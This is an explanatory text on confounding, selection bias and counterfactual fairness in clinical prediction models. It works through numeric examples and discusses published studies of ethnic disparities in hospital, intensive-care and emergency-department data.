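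Limburg and colleagues defend area deprivation indices. In their data, the indices generally predicted hypertension, diabetes and chronic kidney disease better than individual education, poverty or occupation did, although individual education and poverty were better at predicting death. Neighbourhoods may affect health directly, and an index combines several kinds of disadvantage that a single question about income would miss. This is a good argument for using an index to set a clinic's funding, but adjusting for confounding is a different task. An index can predict diabetes well even if two ethnic groups with the same index value differ in deprivation.

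### Why a noisy proxy leaves confounding behind

In the earlier example, X = 0.5A + 0.8U + noise, the true effect of ethnicity (A) is 0.5 when deprivation (U) is a confounder, but a regression on ethnicity alone gives 1.3.

Now suppose the hospital has a proxy for deprivation, P = U + error, such as a short questionnaire that patients fill in carelessly. The error averages zero and is unrelated to everything else. Within each group, U has variance 1 and the error has variance 1.5. The proxy's reliability is the share of its variance within a group that comes from true deprivation, which is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. Adjusting for the proxy works as follows:

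1. Within a group, a patient who scores one point higher on P is on average only 0.4 points more deprived, because the rest of the difference is error.
2. Both U and P average 0 in the majority and 1 in the minority, so both averages equal A. The best linear guess of a patient's deprivation is therefore A + 0.4(P − A), or 0.6A + 0.4P.
3. Putting this guess into the equation for X gives 0.5A + 0.8(0.6A + 0.4P) = 0.98A + 0.32P.

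The regression reports an effect of 0.98 instead of 0.5. The remaining bias is 0.48, which is the original 0.8 multiplied by (1 − 0.4). In general, for a confounder with weight w, a group difference of d and a proxy of reliability r,

remaining bias = w × d × (1 − r).

Comparing two patients with the same proxy score shows where the bias comes from.

| | Majority patient | Minority patient |
|---|---|---|
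| Proxy score, P | 1 | 1 |
| Group's average deprivation | 0 | 1 |
| Best guess of true deprivation | 0.4 | 1 |
| Contribution to X (0.8 × guess) | 0.32 | 0.8 |

The majority patient's score is well above the average for their group, so it is probably partly error. The minority patient's score equals their group's average and needs no such correction. Two patients with the same P therefore still differ by 0.6 points in true deprivation, and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

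A fairness correction based on the estimate of 0.98 would also fail. The minority patient with X = 1.9 would score 1.9 − 0.98 = 0.92 instead of the fair 1.4. Because the nurse's visit requires a score above 1, the patient would still miss it, even though the analyst has adjusted for deprivation.

Better measurement reduces the bias in proportion. A reliability of 0.9 would leave a bias of 0.08. Averaging three questionnaires with independent errors would cut the error variance from 1.5 to 0.5, raise the reliability to two-thirds and leave a bias of about 0.27. Averaging does not work if the proxies share their errors. The three area indices in the study of 1.33 million patients were correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.93, so using all three would add little to using one.

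An analyst who knew the proxy's reliability could remove the bias altogether. Dividing the proxy's coefficient by the reliability (0.32/0.4) gives the true weight of 0.8, and subtracting 0.8 times the group difference in P from the unadjusted 1.3 gives 0.5. But the reliability cannot be calculated from ethnicity, the proxy and X alone. Estimating it requires a sample of patients whose deprivation has been measured properly, which linked census data of the kind Limburg and colleagues used could supply.

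### How an area average behaves differently

Using an area average as a measure of a patient's deprivation introduces Berkson error, in which individuals' true deprivation scatters around the average for their area. Its consequences differ from those of the error in careless questionnaire answers, which scatter around a person's true deprivation.

When an analyst compares minority and majority patients who live in the same area, deprivation does not confound the comparison if the two groups are equally deprived on average within each area. This holds even if the correlation between area averages and individual deprivation is as low as 0.11. If minority residents are more deprived than their majority neighbours by g points, the comparison has a bias of 0.8g.

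The overall 1-point difference between the groups has two parts. The first is the difference between the areas where they live, measured by how deprived the majority residents of those areas are. The second is the gap between neighbours, g. Comparing patients within areas removes only the first part.

| Difference due to where the groups live | Gap between neighbours, g | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
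| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| −0.3 | 1.3 | 1.04 |

In the last row, adjustment makes the bias worse than the original 0.8. This could happen if minority patients were concentrated in a prosperous city but were poorer than the average for their area.

The gap between neighbours of different ethnicity is therefore more important than the correlations that validation studies usually report, but there is little evidence on it. *Validity of geographic-level social determinant of health metrics in pancreatic neuroendocrine tumors* compares statistics for 179 US patients' immediate neighbourhoods with averages for their zip codes, which cover larger areas. The zip code average understated the neighbourhood income of White patients, but the difference for Black patients was not statistically significant. This would fit White patients living in the richer parts of mixed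 zip codes. However, the zip code average overstated poverty in Black patients' neighbourhoods, and 179 patients with a rare tumour are too few to draw a firm conclusion. The study also does not measure differences between households on the same street, because it compares neighbourhoods with larger areas.

### What is usually absent altogether

Some likely confounders, such as migration history, seldom have even a poor proxy in health records. The ethnic categories used in England put a recent arrival from Nigeria in the same group as someone whose Nigerian grandparents settled in London, although the two may differ in wealth, childhood illness and familiarity with the health service. A standard hospital record also has no field for parents' country of birth, the shared cause in the deprivation example.

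Language is missing less often, and the US data on 1.33 million patients included it. When it is missing, an analyst cannot tell whether a patient made few clinic visits because they were healthy or because nobody at the clinic could understand them.

Health records have no routine field for experienced discrimination. Smith and colleagues give an example in which racism both keeps patients from getting a medication and raises their stress. Discrimination can affect both a mediator, such as treatment or adult income, and the patient's health, so leaving it out biases the estimates of direct and indirect effects, though not of the total effect.

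Patients without a regular doctor may arrive at hospital sicker and with fewer recorded diagnoses. Plečko and colleagues suspected that poor access to primary care explained part of the ethnic difference in intensive-care deaths, but neither of their datasets recorded access, so they used the rate of admission to intensive care as a stand-in. Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than other Australians to be admitted for medical (non-surgical) conditions. However, admission rates also depend on how common serious illness is in each group, and a group-level rate cannot be used to identify which patients lacked a regular doctor.

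## How selection into the record acts like a hidden confounder

Health records leave out people as well as variables. A person appears in a hospital's data only after seeking and receiving care, and both steps can depend on ethnicity, income and illness. In *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) argue that this affects almost any clinical question studied with US electronic records, because the characteristic under study and the outcome both influence who uses health services. An analyst who has only a hospital's data has therefore conditioned on a collider before fitting any model.

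As in the earlier example about diabetes and broken hips, gout seems to protect strongly against rheumatoid arthritis among a rheumatology clinic's patients (a risk ratio of 0.11), although the two are unrelated among patients in general. The same can happen with socioeconomic status (SES) in place of one of the diseases. Poor people find it harder to see a doctor and are more likely to see one when they are ill, so those with a record are sicker than poor people in general.

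### How admission can create a protective effect

Suppose a majority and a minority ethnic group each contain 100 people with a mild form of an illness, of whom 2% will die, and 100 with a severe form, of whom 20% will die. Ethnicity affects neither severity nor the risk of death. The local hospital admits every severe case. It admits 20 of the majority group's mild cases, because family doctors treat the rest. It admits 80 of the minority group's mild cases, because that group has less access to family doctors.

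| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases admitted | 20 | 80 |
| Severe cases admitted | 100 | 100 |
| Expected deaths in hospital | 0.4 + 20 = 20.4 | 1.6 + 20 = 21.6 |
| Death rate among admitted patients | 20.4/120 = 17% | 21.6/180 = 12% |
| Death rate among all 200 people | 11% | 11% |

Belonging to the minority has no effect on the risk of death, but it appears to lower that risk by five percentage points. In the hospital, 83% of majority patients and 56% of minority patients are severe cases, so admission has linked ethnicity to severity. If severity is not recorded, the analyst has the same problem as with an unrecorded shared cause of ethnicity and death. Noise variables that are independent in the population are dependent among inpatients.

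The direction of the error depends on which group has more mild cases admitted. If the hospital had admitted 80 mild cases from the majority and 20 from the minority, belonging to the minority would have looked harmful by the same five points.

If severity were fully recorded, a risk model based on it would work for everyone in this example, because the death rate is 2% for mild cases and 20% for severe cases in both groups, inside and outside the hospital. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) gives the general condition that, for given values of the predictors, the average outcome must be the same among selected people as in the whole population.

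Alternatively, the analyst could weight each patient by the inverse of their chance of admission. Each mild majority patient would count five times and each mild minority patient 1.25 times, which restores 100 mild cases in each group and a death rate of 11%. But the analyst cannot work out these chances from the hospital's records, which have no data on people who stayed at home.

### Covid-19 patients in South London

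*Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* notes that few studies have demonstrated this bias with real data. Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues (2024) provide a likely case in *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*. They studied people in hospital with Covid-19 at a South London NHS trust. In the first wave, Black patients' risk of death was 42% lower than White patients', although studies of less restricted populations had found a higher risk for Black people. Adjusting for age, sex, area deprivation, existing illnesses and do-not-resuscitate orders barely changed this, leaving a hazard ratio of 0.63 (confidence interval 0.39 to 1.00).

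Learoyd and colleagues then weighted the patients using admission rates from national data. Among adults who did not die of Covid-19, they estimated that 0.24% of Black people and 0.13% of White people had been in hospital with it. Among those who did die, they assumed that 90% of every ethnic group had been in hospital. The weighted hazard ratio was 1.06, so the apparent protection disappeared. However, the interval of 0.56 to 2.00 is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

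The correction also relies on guesses about people outside the hospital. It assumed that 90% of Londoners who died of Covid-19 died in hospital, but official figures suggested 72% to 82%. Lowering the assumed share for everyone made little difference, while lowering it only for ethnic minorities, in case they had avoided hospitals, raised their estimated risk considerably. The weights refer to all adults, infected or not, so the corrected ratio may partly reflect differences in the chance of catching the virus.

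Adjustment with the hospital's own data cannot repair this type of selection, as the ratio of 0.63 illustrates. Weiskopf and colleagues warn that no later adjustment can. Learoyd and colleagues made more progress, but only by using information about people who were never admitted.

### When a selected sample still gives correct counterfactuals

Fawkes and colleagues worked out when selection does no harm. They start with a whole population in which the protected attribute A satisfies ancestral closure and independent noise, and therefore ignorability. Let S = 1 for the people in the dataset. A model with closure and independent noise, fitted to those people, can give correct counterfactuals if and only if X(a) is independent of A among them, for every group a. They call this ignorability under selection, and prove that it is equivalent to

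P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

for all groups a and a′ and all features x that occur in group a. Here S(a′) is 1 if the person would have entered the dataset as a member of group a′. The left side compares a person's chance of selection with the average for their own group. The right side compares the chance they would have had in the other group with that group's average.

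The invented hospital admits 60% of the majority cases and 90% of the minority cases. For a mild majority case, the left side of the condition is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 and the right side is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89, so the condition fails. The condition would hold if the hospital admitted 20 mild and 100 severe cases from one group and 10 mild and 50 severe cases from the other. The death rate would then be 17% in both groups. Unequal admission rates are therefore harmless if the mix of admitted patients is the same in both groups.

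Fawkes and colleagues see three ways to justify a model of this kind:

- The dataset includes the whole population, as a census does.
- The dataset is a selection, but the features do not influence who enters it, as in a random sample.
- The features and the attribute do influence who enters it, but in a way that balances out exactly, so that the equation above still holds.

Hospital data fail the first two because illness determines who appears in them. The third would hold only by coincidence, and Fawkes and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could argue for it in practice.

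Their condition can also be tested. Since no probability exceeds 1, the equation implies that nobody's chance of selection can exceed their own group's selection rate divided by the other group's. They applied this test to Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census database that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000. Women make up 33% of the dataset but 50.9% of the population, so their selection rate is 0.475 times that of men. The condition therefore requires every woman's chance of selection to be at most 0.475. It fails because Adult includes everyone in the database who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100, so a woman who met them was certain to be included.

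Therefore, no model with closure and independent noise can give correct counterfactuals for sex in the Adult dataset, which Nabi and Shpitser, and separately Chiappa, used in experiments on path-specific fairness. The invented hospital would fail the same test, because a severe majority case is admitted with probability 1, which is above the limit of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. Passing the test would not show that a model is correct.

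The formal argument covers only sex at birth. Fawkes and colleagues exclude race because, for the reasons given earlier, they reject ignorability for it even in a whole population. They also find it unclear which social differences between racial groups a counterfactual about race should correct for. A hospital studying ethnicity faces both this problem and the selection problem, since, as *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) points out, the protected attribute almost always affects who is in a dataset.

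One possible solution is to compare only patients whom the hospital would have admitted whatever their ethnicity. In the invented example, these could be the 100 severe cases and 20 of the mild cases in each group, with a death rate of 17% in both groups. But nothing in the data distinguishes those 20 mild cases in the minority group from the other 60 that the hospital admitted. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that identifying such patients would require strong, untestable assumptions.

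### Intensive care in Australia and Boston

Plečko and colleagues may have found the same pattern as in the invented hospital in real data. They analysed 1,035,890 admissions to intensive care in 181 Australian hospitals between 2018 and 2024, of which 38,736 (3.7%) were of Indigenous patients. They also analysed 38,844 admissions at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, of which 4,640 (11.9%) were of African-American patients. About 7.5% of patients died in hospital in each dataset.

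Their confounders were age, sex and, in Australia only, SES inferred from postcodes. Their mediators were chronic health, diagnosis, severity and whether the admission was planned. The table shows how they divided the difference in death rates, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means more deaths among minority patients.

| Part of the gap (percentage points) | Australia | Boston |
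|---|---|---|
| Spurious | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Indirect | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Direct | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The totals have opposite signs in Australia and Boston, but each part has the same sign in both. The spurious part favours minority patients mainly because they were younger, by an average of 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in Boston. The indirect part counts against them because they had worse chronic health and more urgent admissions. In Australia, 69% of Indigenous patients were admitted for medical rather than surgical reasons, compared with 45% of other patients. Surprisingly, the direct part favours minority patients, who were more likely to survive than other patients with the same recorded characteristics.

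It is doubtful whether the age difference belongs in the spurious part, because ethnicity can affect the age at which a person becomes ill enough for intensive care. Plečko and colleagues think chronic illness and poor access to primary care are the most likely reasons minority patients were younger. If so, age at admission is partly a mediator, and some of the −1.8 and −1.1 should count as part of the indirect effect.

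### The primary-care explanation

In both countries, the protective direct effect appeared among medical admissions but not surgical ones. Plečko and colleagues doubt that biology explains it, because a biological advantage would probably help surgical patients too, and because Indigenous Australians and African-Americans have very different ancestry. They propose instead that minority patients with poor access to primary care end up in intensive care with conditions a family doctor could have treated earlier, while majority patients with the same conditions are admitted only if they are more seriously ill. Since the analysis already adjusts for recorded severity, this can explain the effect only if the severity scores miss part of the difference in illness.

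To test the idea, the researchers compared Australian admissions with census figures, which was possible because the registry covers 98% of the country's intensive care units. The 182% excess of medical admissions mentioned earlier comes from this comparison. At the same age, Indigenous people were also 79% more likely than others to enter intensive care after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely after planned surgery. The researchers then split patients into twelve combinations of age group and admission type. The protective effect tended to be larger in groups where Indigenous people had a larger excess of admissions, with a correlation of 0.45.

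Among patients who left hospital alive, minority patients were more likely to return to intensive care. The pattern across the twelve combinations closely matched that of the protective effect, with correlations of 0.74 in Australia and 0.81 in Boston. In Australia, the correlation between readmission and the excess of admissions was 0.88.

These results fit the primary-care explanation, but they also fit others. There are only twelve combinations, and all three patterns are strongest for medical admissions, so anything that distinguishes medical patients could produce the correlations. If a disease were twice as common in the minority, in both its mild and severe forms, admissions would double and the death rate among inpatients would stay the same. Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on how common each disease was.

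The readmission analysis is also affected by selection, because only patients who survive their first stay can return. If more of the frailest minority patients survive, more of them will be alive to need a second stay, however good their family doctors are. The Boston data include only returns to the same hospital, so a group whose members tend to go elsewhere would seem to need less care.

### Would adding SES strengthen the protective effect?

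Plečko and colleagues argue that missing social factors, such as socioeconomic status in Boston, are unlikely to explain the protective effect, and that adjusting for them would probably make it larger. Minority patients are poorer on average and poverty raises the risk of death, so minority patients should do even better when compared with equally poor majority patients.

Adjusting for deprivation makes the direct effect more negative if, among the patients being compared, deprivation raises the risk of death and minority patients are more deprived. Suppose one unit of deprivation adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of death, and minority patients are one unit more deprived than majority patients with the same recorded characteristics. Adjustment would then change Boston's direct effect from −1.0 to −1.5 percentage points. But the comparison includes only intensive-care patients and matches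 them on severity, and conditioning on either admission or severity can reverse one of these relationships.

Admission can reverse the link between disadvantage and death. Suppose 400 people in each ethnic group have the invented illness, half of them mildly. The hospital admits every severe case, 80% of mild cases without a family doctor, and 20% of mild cases with one. Ethnicity matters only because more minority people lack a family doctor.

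| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| People without a family doctor | 100 of 400 | 300 of 400 |
| Death rate of inpatients without one | 12% | 12% |
| Death rate of inpatients with one | 17% | 17% |
| Death rate of all inpatients | 15.3% | 12.9% |

Minority patients seem to have an advantage of 2.4 points, but it disappears when the analyst compares patients with the same access to a family doctor, even though lacking a doctor is a social disadvantage and is more common in the minority. The same would happen even if lacking a doctor raised every patient's risk of death by a tenth, because the 12% would become 13.2%, still well below 17%.

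Plečko and colleagues give essentially this explanation for their result, but it conflicts with their argument about missing social factors. If poor access to primary care produces the protective effect, at least one missing social factor would account for the effect. Socioeconomic status could also account for it, to the extent that poorer people have less access to a doctor.

Conditioning on severity can reverse the other fact, that the minority is more deprived, just as it made the neutral doctor's minority patients look less frail. Suppose severity is A + U + e, where A is 1 for the minority and 0 for the majority, U is deprivation and e is noise with mean 0. Deprivation averages 0.5 in the minority and 0 in the majority, and both U and e are normally distributed with variance 1 within each group. Among patients with a severity of 2, average deprivation is 1 in the majority but only 0.75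 in the minority, because ethnicity already accounts for part of the minority patients' severity. Adjusting for deprivation would then weaken the protective effect. In this model, the argument that adjusting would strengthen the effect is right only if the minority's average deprivation overall is more than 1 unit above the majority's.

The Australian result provides some support for Plečko and colleagues, since the protective effect remained after adjustment for SES, although postcodes measure SES crudely. Repeating the Australian analysis without SES would be a more direct check, because the protective effect should shrink if their argument is right.

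### Severity scores and missing race

The protective effect could also come from the way doctors score severity. The Boston analysis used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which adds up points for poorly functioning organs. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) studied 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 US hospitals. Among patients with scores below 6, Black patients died less often than White patients (2.7% compared with 3.8%).

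Part of the difference involved the kidney points, which depend on creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than White patients with the same kidney function, so the score may overstate how ill they are. They would then survive more often than White patients with the same score, even without selection at admission. But selection at admission would have the same effect, and Miller and colleagues say they could not determine the cause.

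*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that three scores, including SOFA and a later version of the one used in Australia, predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group in US data, especially for Black and Hispanic patients. By contrast, *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* found that a newer version of SOFA was about equally well calibrated across recorded racial groups in the same Boston database. Repeating the Boston analysis with the newer score would show how much of the −1.0 depends on the older score.

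That evaluation also found that 14.3% of patients had no recorded race, and that 14.1% of those patients died in intensive care, about twice the overall rate. Plečko and colleagues compared only patients recorded as White or African-American. If staff were especially likely to leave race blank for African-American patients who died, the recorded death rate for that group would be too low. The researchers tested the effect of missing ethnicity only in Australia, where it was missing for 5.4% of patients. Imputing the missing values barely changed the results, but the imputation assumed that ethnicity was missing at random.

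### The opposite result from the same registry

The Australian direct effect may not be protective. *Twelve‐month mortality outcomes for Indigenous and non‐Indigenous people* (Secombe, Brown and colleagues, 2022) analysed 330,712 admissions from the same registry between 2017 and 2019. It found that, after adjustment for age, diagnosis, severity and SES, Indigenous patients had 11% higher odds of dying in hospital (interval 1% to 22%). Their odds of dying within a year were 24% higher.

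Planned admissions, which carry a lower risk of death, might explain part of the disagreement. They made up 21.6% of Indigenous patients' admissions and 41.1% of other patients'. Plečko and colleagues adjusted for them directly, whereas Secombe and colleagues adjusted for the diagnosis on admission. They also left out 35% of admissions, in many cases because the registry had no key for linking them to death records. The effect is weak evidence about how hospitals treat Indigenous patients because its sign changes between two reasonable analyses of the same registry.

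Secombe and colleagues also used a broader definition that counted patients as Indigenous if either the registry or the national death index recorded them as such. The adjusted odds of death within a year were then 55% higher instead of 24%. But the death index lists only people who have died, so everyone it added to the Indigenous group had died. Much of the increase may therefore come from the change in definition.

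*Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) extends the decomposition to how long patients survive after entering intensive care. The method can handle patients lost to follow-up after admission, but it still requires that the mediators share no hidden cause with ethnicity or survival. Its causal diagram begins at admission, so people whom a family doctor kept out of intensive care are missing from this analysis too.

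## How clinical studies construct counterfactual patients

To test a clinical model for counterfactual fairness, researchers have to decide what a patient's record would have contained had the patient belonged to another group. Some change only the recorded ethnicity. Others infer a hidden variable from the record and use it to generate a new record. Hidden confounders affect these methods differently, partly because researchers use them to answer different questions.

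### Changing only the recorded attribute

Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025) studied 173,856 visits to a US emergency department in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*. Their model predicted which patients would wait at least 30 minutes for an examination room. It missed 15% of the long waits among Hispanic patients, compared with 24% among both non-Hispanic White and non-Hispanic Black patients. For a counterfactual analysis, they recoded Hispanic patients as non-Hispanic White, kept all other features unchanged and ran the model again. They ran the same kind of test for Black patients, women and people without insurance.

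Kusner and colleagues' definition, which the study cites, requires the analyst to recompute everything that the attribute affects. The study has no causal diagram and uses a different test. Its waiting-time model also uses language, insurance, marital status and whether the patient has a primary care doctor. The test recodes a Hispanic patient who speaks Spanish as a non-Hispanic White patient who still speaks Spanish. Waits were long for 56% of visits by Spanish speakers and 47% of visits by English speakers, so the model's prediction for this patient may change little.

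The results are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that the recoding improved the share of missed long waits for every attribute, but in their table the share is 21% for the original model overall and 21% after each change. Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals, and individual predictions could change in ways that cancel out and leave the average the same. The analysis compares the new predictions with the patients' actual waits, but those waits might also have been different if the patients had belonged to another group.

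Some descriptions of counterfactual fairness encourage the shortcut of changing a patient's protected attribute while leaving their other variables fixed. The 2022 review *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* calls a predictor fair if its output stays the same when each patient's attribute is "flipped". Carey and Wu paraphrase the definition as changing the attribute with "all other attributes been equal", although their formula lets other variables respond to the change.

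The two tests can give opposite results, as the earlier deprivation example shows. The feature X equals 0.5A + 0.8U + noise, where U is unrecorded deprivation, and a minority patient (A = 1) has X = 1.9. The table shows how much three possible scores would change if this patient were in the majority.

| Score | Only A changes | A changes and X responds, if U is a confounder | A changes and X responds, if A causes U |
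|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| X − 0.5A | +0.5 | 0 | −0.8 |
| X − 1.3A | +1.3 | +0.8 | 0 |

The score X passes a test that changes only the attribute A, even though X is unfair in both causal scenarios, while two scores that are each fair in one scenario fail. Any model that leaves out ethnicity passes automatically, including the insurer's price based on car colour. The test is certain to agree with Kusner and colleagues' definition only when the attribute affects none of the model's other inputs.

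Hidden confounders cannot bias this test, because the researchers choose every input and observe the model's output directly. For example, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* examines language models that assess emergency patients. It uses 12 versions of each patient with identical clinical details, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories, for a total of 2,280 cases. Like the résumé experiments, this can detect a direct response to the recorded race or sex, but not unfairness that arises because poor access to care left some patients with incomplete records.

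### Generating a new record from a hidden variable

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lets the rest of the record change along with ethnicity. The study used data on 129,633 adults admitted to hospital at Stanford from 2010 onwards. At the end of the day of admission, its models predicted whether a patient would stay at least seven days (20.1% did) or die in hospital (2.3% did). The inputs were 368,117 yes-or-no features, mostly recording whether the patient's history included a particular diagnosis, prescription, procedure or test order.

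Their criterion relaxes counterfactual fairness by requiring a patient and their counterfactual version to get the same prediction only if both have the same outcome. If a patient died but would have survived as a member of another group, the two predictions may differ, whereas ordinary counterfactual fairness would require them to match.

Pfohl and colleagues generated counterfactual patients by assuming a simple causal diagram in which ethnicity (A) and a set of hidden variables (U) both affect the record (X) and the outcome (Y). The diagram has no arrow from X to Y, so a past treatment in the record cannot affect the risk of death. It also has no connection between A and U, so ethnicity cannot share a hidden cause with any other variable. They call U "unobserved confounders", but U confounds only the relationship between the record and the outcome.

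They then trained a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. It creates a counterfactual patient as follows:

1. The first network takes the patient's record and ethnicity and infers a distribution of likely values for U.
2. The researchers change A and leave U as it is.
3. The second network takes U and the new A, and generates a record and an outcome.

During training, the second network learns to reproduce real patients' records and outcomes. An extra penalty pushes the inferred values of U towards the same distribution in every ethnic group, which enforces the assumption that U and A are independent.

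Finally, the researchers trained a predictor to minimise its errors on real patients, its errors on generated patients, and a fairness penalty. When a patient and their counterfactual version have the same outcome, the penalty is the squared difference between their predicted log-odds. The table shows the results as the researchers increased the penalty's weight. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

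| Weight on the fairness penalty | AUC, long stay | AUC, death | Average penalty, death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.851 | 0.893 | not reported |
| 0 | 0.843 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
| 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.856 | 0.0189 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.00456 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.800 | 0.000355 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.800 | 0.00000122 |

Under this fairness criterion, performance barely fell for predicting long stays, but the AUC for predicting deaths fell by 0.093. About a third of that drop was present even when the fairness penalty had zero weight, perhaps because these models also leave out recorded ethnicity and learn from generated patients.

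Before the penalty took effect, changing a Black patient's group to any other group lowered the model's predicted risk of a long stay on average, and changing another patient's group to Black raised it, even though the outcome stayed the same. Heavier penalties greatly reduced these differences.

However, the comparison is always between a real patient and one generated by the autoencoder. The average penalty for deaths fell by a factor of more than 70,000, which shows that the predictor became more consistent with the autoencoder. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may differ arbitrarily from the real process and still produce the same distribution of recorded data. A model that they judge fair may therefore be unfair in reality. They add that Kusner and colleagues' original criterion has the same weakness when it relies on a learned model.

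In the deprivation example, an autoencoder built on the Stanford diagram has to give U the same distribution in both groups, so it would attribute the whole 1.3-point difference in X to ethnicity. It could fit the records perfectly, and the score X − 1.3A would satisfy ordinary counterfactual fairness under this model. If deprivation is a confounder, that score is 0.8 points too low for every minority patient.

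The Stanford groups also include 3,593 patients of "unknown" race, 7.2% of whom died, about three times the overall rate. The method treats "unknown" as another group to which a patient could have belonged. But the label only means that race was not recorded, and a patient's condition may have caused that gap if staff had less chance to ask patients who arrived close to death.

### When proxies reveal a hidden confounder

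Pfohl and colleagues adapted their autoencoder from *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (2017), which uses noisy proxies for a hidden confounder to estimate causal effects. That paper reports results competitive with the best existing methods on standard benchmarks, and greater robustness to hidden confounding on artificial and modified real data. Pfohl and colleagues say earlier work guarantees a correct answer if the causal diagram is right and the data are enough to learn the joint distribution of all the variables, including the hidden one. The second condition is hard to meet because the hidden variable is never in the data. Pfohl and colleagues claim no such guarantee for their own method, which uses a different diagram.

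*A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021) examines whether the autoencoder would find the correct effect with unlimited data, a question the original paper left open. It points out that some simpler models with hidden confounders are known to give correct results, and concludes that the autoencoder works under some assumptions but not others.

A linear example shows what kind of assumptions matter. In the earlier example of the careless questionnaire, adjusting for one noisy measure of deprivation gave an effect of ethnicity of 0.98 instead of 0.5. An analyst who knew the questionnaire's reliability could correct this. A second questionnaire with the same amount of error offers a way to estimate the reliability:

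1. Within each ethnic group, each questionnaire has variance 2.5, of which 1 comes from true deprivation and 1.5 from error.
2. If the two errors are independent, only true deprivation makes the questionnaires agree, so their covariance is 1.
3. The reliability is therefore 1/2.5 = 0.4.
4. The correction described earlier then gives the true weight of deprivation, 0.32/0.4 = 0.8, and the correct effect of ethnicity, 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5.

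This works only if the errors are independent. Suppose both questionnaires ask about the past week, and an unusual week affects both sets of answers. If this shared error has variance 0.5, the covariance is 1.5 and the reliability appears to be 0.6. The analyst would then estimate the effect of ethnicity as 1.3 − 0.32/0.6 = 0.77. The analyst could not detect the mistake from these data, because a larger spread in true deprivation could produce the same covariances.

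Ethnicity must also have no influence on the answers except through deprivation. If minority patients understated their deprivation by 0.5 points on both questionnaires, the groups' average scores would differ by only 0.5 points, and the estimated effect would be 1.3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Health records probably violate both conditions. Diagnoses, prescriptions and test orders all depend on how often a patient sees a doctor, so patients with little access to care have gaps in all of them. Adding thousands more such features would not make their errors independent. Access also differs by ethnicity, so a latent variable inferred from the record may partly measure contact with the health service rather than health.

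In the Stanford model, even perfect proxies for deprivation would not help, because its diagram attributes any group difference in deprivation to ethnicity.

### Three recent tools

*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026), *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) and Plečko's method for survival times (2026) construct counterfactuals in other ways.

| Work | Data | Counterfactual | Assumption about what is unrecorded | Did the researchers test it? |
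|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souligne and Subbian | 3,880 US patients with glaucoma | Patients get random group labels | Recorded features capture the link between group and outcome | No |
| Roy and colleagues | Synthetic patients, 12,000 for each of 16 diseases | Features that stand in for group membership take another group's values | None about confounders, as they claim no causal effect, but the analyst must pick the right features | They tested the choice of features |
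| Plečko | 249,958 Australian intensive-care patients | Ethnicity changes along one type of pathway at a time | No hidden shared causes, except between ethnicity and the recorded confounders | No |

Souligne and Subbian predicted which patients would have surgery within six months of a glaucoma diagnosis. Their model identified 78% of the White women who had surgery but only 45% of the White men. Looking at race alone would have hidden most of this disparity, because the gap between Black and White patients was only 8 percentage points. The researchers then shuffled the group labels 200 times to see how large such gaps would be if group membership made no difference. They concluded that, given the recorded features, the disparities were consistent with chance.

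Shuffling labels shows what chance would produce, but not what would have happened to a particular patient in another group. The raw gap of 33 points also looks too large to be due to chance. If 18.7% of the test patients had surgery, as in the whole cohort, the test set included about 45 White women and 46 White men who had surgery, and the gap would be more than three times its standard error.

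The difference between the two results may come from how the tool calculates its counterfactual error rates. It uses outcome probabilities that a model estimates from the recorded features, so an unrecorded reason for surgery could affect the raw gap but be missing from the counterfactual one. The tool also has a "doubly robust" mode, which combines two statistical models and can tolerate an error in one of them. Both models use the same recorded features, so this mode does not protect against a hidden confounder.

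Souligne and Subbian warn that their measure approaches zero when group and outcome are only weakly related, and that a low value does not prove fairness. They describe it as a diagnostic of the model, not a causal effect.

To see how their tool could fail, Roy and colleagues tested it on simulated patients for whom they knew the source of each disparity. In some datasets, they inflated certain clinical features for a disadvantaged group without changing its true risk, so that a model relying on those features would make misleading predictions. In others, they made the recorded outcomes less accurate for uninsured patients. The tool replaces the suspect features with another group's values and measures how much the predictions change, compared with a matched dataset with no added disparity.

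With the right features, the tool gave the correct answer in all 144 cases, including the 48 that had no added disparity. With unrelated features, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault. It reported no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the other 12 to inaccurate outcomes, with no warning that anything was wrong. When both problems were present, it reported only one, because it can give only a single answer.

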